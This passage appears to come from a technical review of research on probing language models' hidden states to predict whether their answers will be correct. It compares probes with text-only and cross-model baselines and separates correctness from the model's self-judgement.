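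Longer task descriptions tend to be harder, and a logistic regression on the number of tokens in the prompt alone scored 0.657. To remove the effect of length from the probe, Di Cicco fitted each coordinate $h_j$ of the hidden state as a straight-line function of the prompt length $n$ and kept only the remainder:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

The probe still scored 0.842 on these remainders. So length explains little of the result, at least as far as its effect is linear.

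Length is a weak proxy for difficulty, though. The 444 tasks include easy, medium and hard ones, and a probe that detected only these levels could score well. Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty level or compare the probe with a classifier that reads the task text.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* made this comparison on the same benchmark. For two Qwen2.5 coding models, a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt scored 0.86 and 0.84, while linear probes scored 0.91 and 0.90. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the word classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 against 0.81. The target was slightly different (whether any of five attempts passed), but the result suggests that most of the advantage of Di Cicco's probe over prompt length could come from the wording of the tasks.

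The reported margin of error, ±0.008, is also too small. It comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks, so it measures how much the score varies with the choice of split but not how much it would change with new tasks.

### More reasoning, weaker probes

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a question-only probe sees none of them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested how this affects the probe with GPT-OSS 20B, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The researchers sampled five answers to each maths problem and predicted whether the most common one would be right. The last four columns show AUROCs, averaged over three benchmarks:

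| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe got steadily worse as the model reasoned more. The neural-network probe recovered to 0.76 at high effort, so the researchers suggest that the information is still in the hidden states but a weighted sum can't extract it from the form it is in. Other results in the study count against this. When the probes predicted the share of attempts that succeed, the neural network's rank correlation with the true share was 0.44 at low and medium effort and 0.11 at high effort, while the linear probe's fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

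A simpler explanation is that success becomes harder to predict from the question by any method. The baselines, which don't use hidden states, fell as well. The linear probe's lead over word frequencies shrank from 0.10 at low effort to 0.06 at high effort, much less than the probe's score fell. When a model can notice and fix its mistakes while reasoning, the outcome depends more on what it writes after the question. Few failures remain, which also makes the labels less informative.

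The study also compared how hard problems are for language models and for people. It used about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for secondary-school students, each with a difficulty rating based on the students' results. Linear probes on the models' hidden states predicted these ratings much better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64).

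A probe that used only this estimate would predict the model's failures no better than the students' ratings do. The probe trained on the model's results did better than the ratings at all three settings, so it detects something more specific to models, though this could be what is hard for language models in general rather than GPT-OSS in particular. GPT-OSS seems to respond partly to how hard a problem is for people, since it writes longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it can solve them reliably.

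The researchers also used the probes to choose which of five models or reasoning settings should answer a question. For each option $i$, a probe estimates the chance of success $\hat{p}_i$, and the system picks the option with the highest

$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda\hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the expected cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a strong model has a 0.9 chance of success at a cost of 1, and a weak one a 0.7 chance at a cost of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 0.80 and 0.69, so the strong model answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 0.40 and 0.65, so the weak one does.

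On the MATH benchmark, this system matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort and cost about 70% less. On grade-school problems, it saved money by using a small maths model that was already as accurate as the expensive ones. Choosing that model takes almost no ability to judge single questions, so the savings are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### The first tokens of reasoning

If the question alone is a weak predictor of whether the answer will be correct, the first words of the reasoning may be a better one. Kirin tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model was given logic puzzles in which it had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

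In Kirin's earlier tests, the probe read all of the reasoning up to the final-answer line. But in one set of puzzles, 56% of replies stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer already given instead of predicting success. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes replies that state an answer within them.

On the first set of puzzles, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.758 and the probabilities of the 48 tokens scored 0.515. A baseline that used only the prompt's length and the number of reasoning steps the puzzle needs scored 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the number of steps and rules. This baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain of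 0.053 over the baseline just includes zero.

These results suggest that much of the probe's ability to predict success across puzzles could come from the puzzles' difficulty, but they don't show how much does. A question-only probe would read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Adding that state to the facts about the puzzle improved prediction by only 0.026, which could be chance.

The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same puzzle, compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this, and a question-only probe would score exactly 50%, so this part of the signal must come from the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

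The text of the reasoning contains this signal too, since a word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. The probe and the classifier both seem to detect replies that will settle on an answer too early. On a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong reply gave its answer first and 52% otherwise.

The within-puzzle result also comes from a single model and task. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on grade-school maths and in 57% of pairs on another version of Ouro. Neither result was clearly different from chance.

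### Controls for claims of self-knowledge

Showing that a question-only probe detects what a model knows requires several controls. The probe should be compared with a classifier that uses only the question's text, such as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' embedding classifier, because prompt length is too weak a baseline. The comparison should also use new kinds of question, but success on them isn't enough if their subjects vary in fame.

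The difficulty of a question and the fame of its subject need their own baselines, such as page views for questions about people and places or the number of reasoning steps for puzzles. Human difficulty ratings work less well because models and students find different problems hard. Refusals need to be scored separately because they can be easier to predict than errors.

The most convincing test changes what the model knows while keeping the question the same, so that no property of the question can explain a change in the probe's score. Gottesman and Geva did this by training Llama 2 on articles about certain entities. Researchers could extend this to whole questions by teaching a model some facts, withholding others of the same kind, and checking whether the probe's scores rise only for the facts the model has learned.

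When retraining the model is too expensive, the baseline can be a probe trained on a different model's hidden states to predict the first model's successes. If it does as well as the first model's own probe, the score reflects how hard the question is for language models in general.

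## Whether a model's own activations reveal more than an outside observer sees

Privileged information is information about a model's correctness that an outside observer can't get. A probe on another model's hidden states is a demanding control for it, because the other model was also trained on a wide range of text and its states can distinguish famous questions from obscure ones. If this probe predicts the first model's mistakes as well as a probe on the first model's own states does, those states offer no detectable privileged information. In that case, a company can monitor a commercial model from its text alone, without its activations.

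Hidden states are a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, so nothing in them is secret from someone who has both. An outside observer is one that lacks the weights. Researchers have compared probes with three such observers:

| Observer | What it can use | What a tie with the model's own probe suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The wording of the question, and sometimes of the answer | The probe may only detect the type of question |
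| Another language model's hidden states | The same text, plus the other model's knowledge | The signal is difficulty or knowledge that models share |
| The model's own output probabilities | The probability the model gives to each possible next token | The hidden states add nothing to what the model already outputs |

An observer that sees both the question and the model's answer may know the right answer and check the model's against it. A strong observer can then beat a probe trained on the model's own activations, even if the model has privileged information. An observer that sees only the question has no answer to check, so question-only tests are a cleaner way to find out whether the model has such information.

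Skipping these comparisons can lead to false claims about self-knowledge. In one earlier experiment, language models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own hidden states, which looked like introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the experiment with classifiers that used only the first-layer representations of the input, before any real processing. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. The paper also argues that privileged information would not be enough to show introspection, because every computation in a language model uses hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody takes that as evidence that the model is examining itself.

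### One model predicting another's mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When given both the question and the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen also answered more MMLU questions correctly (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama), so it may just have been better at judging answers.

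They therefore repeated the test without the answers. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's successes with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have done about as well. Since neither model beat a constant guess, their accuracies can't show much about which has better information. Comparing AUROCs would have been more useful.

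Xiao and colleagues then trained a general predictor, a copy of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned on graded answers from eight different models. It sees the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. They compared it with predictors trained on the answers of one model each, using the same total amount of data. These are the AUROCs on MMLU:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Gemma 3 27B's answers |
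|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Predictor for that model only | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| General predictor | 0.890 | 0.865 |

The model-specific predictors in the table, like the general one, were fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B that used only text. The result therefore doesn't compare text with hidden states, though later papers cite it as evidence that a general predictor matches probes on a model's own states. It does show that data on other models' mistakes helps, presumably because models tend to fail on similar questions.

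*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same kind of tie for a different target. It trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* argues that such ties can hide privileged information. Suppose that models A and B each get half of 100 questions right and have the same result on 80 of them:

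| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B will succeed, contains no information about A, and has an AUROC of 0.80 when used to predict A's successes. If a probe on A's own states also scored 0.80, a researcher would conclude that A has no privileged information, even though both models might have plenty.

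The study tested this on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, the researchers trained logistic regressions on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They took the hidden states from the model itself, from each of the other two models, and from an 8-billion-parameter text-embedding model. They repeated this at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROCs.

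On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states did almost no better than outside probes. The two matched on maths for all three models and on factual questions for two. Gemma's own states had a lead of about 0.02 on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models were correct, so they may just represent questions better in general.

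Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. The researchers therefore scored the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This left roughly 1,600 to 2,300 of 10,000 questions on TriviaQA, but only 142 to 216 of about 1,000 on GSM1K.

The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. The example above shows why. Among the 20 questions on which A and B differ, A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe trained on B's states for just those questions could learn to detect B's success and reverse it, which would predict A's correctness perfectly without any information from A.

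The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model. The results come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B.

| Model predicted | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
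| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

On the disagreements, a model's own states had an advantage for facts in nearly every case. The reported advantage of about 5% is the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closes, not a difference in AUROC.

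Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1, so the best outside probe scored about 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. For the three smaller models, the same calculation gives 0.50 to 0.57 for their own probes on the disagreements, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on all factual questions. At the best single layer, these probes reach 0.53 to 0.59. The privileged information seems to be real, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

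The disagreements also put outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example, the perfect detector of B's success would get an AUROC of 0 on the 20 disagreements, because it would rank the questions in exactly the wrong order. Any outside probe that partly relies on its own model's chance of success has a milder form of this problem. The researchers consider whether the disagreements are simply harder questions, but argue that difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes' scores fell further. That is a fair reply, and the gap does suggest that each model's states contain information specific to that model. But the gap on these questions overstates the gain from using a model's own activations on ordinary questions, which was close to zero.

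For maths, the models' own states had no reliable advantage even on the disagreements. On MATH, the differences were between −0.004 and −0.011. On GSM1K, outside probes led by 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layer for the three smaller models, though on very few questions. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised. The lack of advantage could also arise because question-only probes are applied before the model writes its working, which can run to 2,048 tokens here.

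The results by layer fit the memory explanation for facts. The advantage was about zero in the early layers, became positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and grew from there. Ferrando and colleagues' directions for known and unknown names would produce a similar pattern.

Another control shows how much of the score comes from names and topics. The researchers reduced each question to a sentence listing its names and nouns, gave the model that sentence, and trained probes to predict the model's success on the original question. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On MATH they kept 76%, probably because terms such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard problem. On GSM1K they performed at chance, since words like "savings account" don't indicate what arithmetic is needed.

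### Another model's states after the answer

Once an answer is written, an outside model can process the whole text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained a LoRA detector on each of five models, using that model's own long answers, and tested every detector on the other models' answers. A detector's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and all the detectors did better on answers from smaller models.

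Both patterns suggest that the detectors partly check facts against what their own model knows. A large model can recognise a small model's invented citation, but a small model can't confirm an obscure fact that a large model got right. The researchers acknowledge that the size effect may also arise because larger models get larger LoRA matrices, which give them more capacity to learn.

Tan and colleagues' experiment with a second model also fits this. The answering model's own states added nothing beyond what their strongest outside model provided, at least for errors that a model repeats consistently.

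Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector for statements that a supplied document doesn't support. It uses the hidden states of a separate model, the observer, and never those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer processes the document, question and answer without generating text. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 human-labeled answers and tested it on 2,700 answers from six models, including GPT-4.

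With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728, although Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one prompt and regard these scores as a lower bound. Testing on one of the six models after leaving it out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. The main scores are somewhat inflated, because the share of bad answers ranges from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a detector can score higher by recognising which kind of model wrote the text. When the AUROC was computed within each model and then averaged, the best observer scored 0.857.

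This is good evidence that a detector can work without the activations of the model that wrote the answer. It is weaker evidence against privileged information, because the document is in the text and any competent reader can check the answer against it without relying on the model's memory. Rathmayr and colleagues also didn't test a probe on the answering model's own states under the same conditions, so we don't know how much performance a detector loses without them.

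*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* compared the two on the same benchmark, with the task of marking each wrong token. Probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer did poorly, and a detector that didn't use those states did much better. That detector uses 33 numbers per token, such as whether the word appears in the document, how strongly a separate model rates the sentence as contradicting the document, and how unlikely the word is according to a small outside model. Adding the hidden states to these numbers lowered the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.793 on Mistral 7B's answers and from 0.770 to 0.748 on Llama 2 7B's.

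The result shows that, for errors of this kind, comparing the text with the document is more useful than reading the activations of the model that wrote the text. The study's conclusion that the model doesn't "know" it is hallucinating goes too far. Extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse, so the fall in performance means that the detector fitted noise in the 16,384 added inputs. Probes on whole answers also do far better, as noted earlier.

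### The model's own output probabilities

A model's output probabilities can also contain information that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, yes or no. They used 600 valid arguments, built from 30 logical structures on 20 topics, and made 600 invalid ones by changing one thing in the conclusion, usually by adding or removing a negation.

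Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered yes all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states, always tested on a logical structure missing from the probe's training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964. At first glance, this looks like a strong case of hidden knowledge.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logits of the two possible answers. The margin between them is

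$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

and the model says yes whenever $m$ is above 0. This margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training at all. The model gave valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones in most cases, but every margin was positive. The average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have 3 and 2. The margins rank the valid conclusions above the invalid ones, yet the model answers yes to all four. Answering yes only when $m$ is above 3.5 would get all four right. Villuri and colleagues applied this correction to the real model. They fitted one threshold, about 2.93, on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needs no labels, provided that half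 the conclusions are known to be valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin to about zero.

On larger models, the probe had little left to add:

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
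| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no", but its margins were fine. The probe's lead of 0.008 is only just distinguishable from zero. Part of that lead is expected, because the margin is also a weighted sum of a hidden state, but its weights come from the model's training, while the probe's are fitted to this task's labels.

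The probe's small lead over the margin was still useful. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time. The lead was larger on a different task, where the 0.6B model had to say whether an ant that makes two or three moves on a grid ends at a given position, and the probe scored 0.704 to the margin's 0.587. The margin can also fail badly when the answer format changes. When the 4B model had to answer with an arbitrary letter instead of yes or no, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards, which changing the threshold can't fix.

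On the logic task, an outside observer's performance depended on how well it could reason. A text encoder scored 0.642, while a probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5 mini, a 3.8B-parameter model, scored 0.990, higher than the 0.6B model's own probe. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the argument, so a better reasoner can judge it better, and the smaller model's activations contain little relevant information that a strong observer can't get from the text.

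A wrong threshold also doesn't fully explain hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* found a gap between probes and output scores by comparing rankings, which don't change when the threshold moves, so the gap must have another cause. Results for facts may differ from results for logic, as they differed from results for maths in *Masked by Consensus*.

### What would settle the question

No experiment described here compares all the observers on the same answers. *Masked by Consensus* doesn't test output probabilities and uses states only up to the end of the question. Rathmayr and colleagues don't probe the answering model's states, and Villuri and colleagues' main test uses prepared conclusions instead of text the model wrote. A better test would train every detector on the same labels for one set of generated answers, using the following sources: the answering model's own states, the states of an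 equally capable model and of a stronger one, a text classifier, and the answering model's output probabilities with a fitted threshold.

Because the detectors overlap, comparing their scores would not be enough, and the useful number is how much the AUROC rises when a classifier that already has all the outside signals also gets the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Kirin measured this increase on logic puzzles. The same calculation could be done for factual questions, where privileged information is most likely to exist.

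A cleaner test of whether privileged information exists would extend the teaching experiment suggested earlier to two copies of one model. Each copy would learn a different half of several thousand invented facts and then answer questions about all of them. The copies would have the same general knowledge and the same ability to judge a question's difficulty, and the wording of a question would not reveal which copy had learned the fact. If the first copy's states predict which questions it gets right and the second copy's states do not, the information is privileged. Gottesman and Geva's retraining experiment suggests that this would happen.

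That would still leave open how large the effect is on real questions, which probably depends on the models. The main results above come from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the test on disagreements used models with at most 32 billion. If stronger models succeed and fail on increasingly similar questions, privileged information will matter for fewer of them. If their remaining errors differ more from model to model, as Tan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama tentatively suggests, access to a model's own activations could become more useful, but so could checking its answers with a different model.

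## Whether a probe follows the truth or the model's own judgement

When a model's answer is correct, the model has usually recalled it from something it learned about the subject, and it usually says yes when asked whether the answer is correct. An accuracy probe that detects only recall, or only this endorsement, can therefore score well on ordinary questions. Telling whether a probe detects correctness, recall or endorsement requires testing it on answers for which the three differ.

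### False answers built on real knowledge

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination, a false answer that comes from what the model has learned about the subject. An unassociated hallucination is close to a guess, as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says that she was born in Portland.

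The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

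This cut-off is strict, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Some of the "unassociated" errors may depend on the name as much as many correct answers do, so the 16% share of associated errors could be too low.

Cheang and colleagues compared how the model produces each kind of answer, using an earlier account of how models recall facts. In that account, early layers add what the model has learned about a person to the hidden states of the name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Disrupting any of these steps affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, and unassociated errors much less. As the researchers acknowledge, the result for attention partly follows from how they sorted the errors, but the results for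 the name and the last token are separate evidence.

The hidden states at the last token showed the same pattern. By layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between the states of different questions (1 means two vectors point the same way) was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model has little information to add about a person, the states mostly keep what the prompts have in common, so they form a cluster that a probe can easily find. The associated errors were mixed in with the correct answers.

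The detectors did much worse on associated errors. These are the AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers on Llama:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
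| Person's fame (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on the others.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. This fits most of the table, but the probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance, while the answer's probability did not help. The probe may have detected a weak signal for correctness, or it may have learned which of the four kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. It read only the last layer, so the experiment could understate the signal.

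Associated errors, the kind that probes struggle with, were most common for famous people. Among the people with the fewest page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so about three errors in ten were associated. A test that uses mostly obscure names will therefore overstate how well a probe would do on the questions people usually ask.

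The same difficulty arose in training a model to refuse. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly.

### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

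A model can also recall an answer and then reject it when asked, so whether it endorses the answer has to be tested separately. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had already shown that a probe can predict Gemma's verdict on its own wrong answers almost perfectly. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked whether accuracy probes that seem to detect correctness are detecting the model's own verdict instead.

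Lu prepared the answers in four steps:

1. Sample eight answers to each question, keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and pick one of each at random.
2. For each answer, ask the model in a separate turn, "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No", and compute the probability of yes.
3. Keep the pair only if both probabilities are clear, meaning at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.
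4. Record the hidden state at the last token of each answer, without the judgement question in the text.

This gives four groups:

| | Endorsed by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

If a model answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14 and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.86, the answer belongs in group C.

Comparing right answers that the model rejects (B) with wrong answers that it endorses (C) can show whether a probe detects correctness or self-judgement. A probe for correctness should score B higher, and a probe for self-judgement should score C higher. Groups A and D can't distinguish the two, because correctness and self-judgement agree there.

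Lu computes three directions from the average hidden states $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$, $\mu_C$ and $\mu_D$ of the groups:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$$

$$W_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

The judgement direction comes from comparing answers the model endorses with answers it rejects, while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction comes from comparing right with wrong answers, while holding the model's judgement fixed. Their sum is the mixed direction, which resembles what an ordinary accuracy probe learns when the model endorses most right answers and rejects most wrong ones.

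A small example shows how the mixed direction can prefer wrong answers. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 for an endorsed answer and −2 for a rejected one. The averages are then A = (1, 2), B = (1, −2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−1, −2), so the mixed direction is (2, 4). Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding gives these scores:

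| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| B: right, rejected | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | −2 − 8 = −10 |

The wrong but endorsed answers (C) score above the right but rejected ones (B) because self-judgement changes the hidden state more than correctness does. In Lu's simplified model, the average score of C exceeds that of B by $4(j^2 - c^2)$, where $j$ and $c$ are the sizes of the judgement and correctness effects. Here $j = 2$ and $c = 1$, so the gap is 12. The same kind of subtraction explains how a probe trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards.

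An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem. If groups A and D have 45 answers each and groups B and C have five each, there are 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The mixed direction puts only the 25 pairs of a B and a C answer in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.99.

### What transferred between maths and films

Lu tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on maths problems with numeric answers and on questions about which actor played a film character. Lu computed the directions in one domain and applied them unchanged to groups B and C in the other. Lu averaged the AUROCs over all layers between 40% and 80% of the way through each model to avoid picking the best layer.

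| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

Each direction's score measures how well it ranks answers by the property it is named after. The judgement direction always scored above chance. The correctness direction always scored below chance, although one of the eight confidence intervals included 0.5. Because every endorsed answer in groups B and C is wrong, a correctness score of 0.300 means the direction ranked the wrong answer higher in 70% of pairs.

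People who train accuracy probes don't normally collect self-judgements, so Lu also computed a direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average state of wrong answers from that of right ones. In all eight transfers, this direction tended to score wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. This is the most worrying result for published probes, because the direction was computed without the model's verdicts.

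On new questions from the same domain, the judgement direction scored 0.649 to 0.915, while the correctness direction was above chance only for Llama on maths (0.693). The change of domain therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between them.

The gap between the two directions also remained when Lu estimated them from differences between two answers to the same question, which removes the effect of the question's difficulty, and when Lu adjusted the scores for the answer's length and probability. Shuffled labels or random directions didn't produce a gap of similar size. Lu also applied the directions to MMLU and to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, inserting an answer letter as the model's reply. In all 16 combinations, the judgement direction was above chance and the correctness direction below it. After a further adjustment for the answer letter, the gap disappeared in one of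 the 16.

### A small signal for correctness

The hidden states may still contain information about correctness despite the below-chance scores. If the correctness and self-judgement directions partly align, scores along the correctness direction also reflect self-judgement. In groups B and C, where correctness and self-judgement conflict, the ranking follows whichever signal is stronger.

Lu's supplementary analysis better separates correctness from self-judgement. It uses all four groups, compares answers to the same question, and estimates how much a transferred score depends on each factor. For the correctness direction, the coefficient on self-judgement was 0.35 to 0.69. The coefficient on correctness was smaller, 0.10 to 0.23, but positive in all eight transfers, so right answers still scored slightly higher when self-judgement was held fixed.

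That remainder could still reflect finer differences in the model's own judgement. Lu reduces the verdict to yes or no, so an answer with a 0.72 probability of yes counts the same as one with 0.99. If correct answers tend to get a higher probability of yes, a direction that detects only the model's judgement would rank them above incorrect answers with the same verdict.

In the experiments where probes chose the right answer from several answers to the same question, the probes may have detected only which answer the model endorsed. In Lu's counts, when a model endorsed one answer in a pair and rejected the other, the endorsed answer was right in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and domain, so a probe that detected only endorsement would often choose correctly.

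The model's endorsement of an answer doesn't fully explain probe results. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than P(True), which is a graded measure of that endorsement. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also found that a probe could detect when a computation was running on corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the output looked plausible. Detecting corrupted input is different from detecting incorrect answers, but the result shows that hidden states can contain signs of a problem that don't appear in what the model says about its answer.

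The scope of Lu's result is limited in three ways:

- The answers are a selected sample. For Qwen2.5 7B, only 1,101 of 17,856 film questions produced both a usable right answer and a usable wrong one, and the confidence filter then reduced these to 912. The results don't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in normal use.
- The largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the directions are simple differences between averages. A probe trained by logistic regression on the task itself might find more.
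- Self-judgement is one yes-or-no question. The reply may depend on how familiar the answer looks or on a general tendency to say yes.

### When a model repeats its mistake

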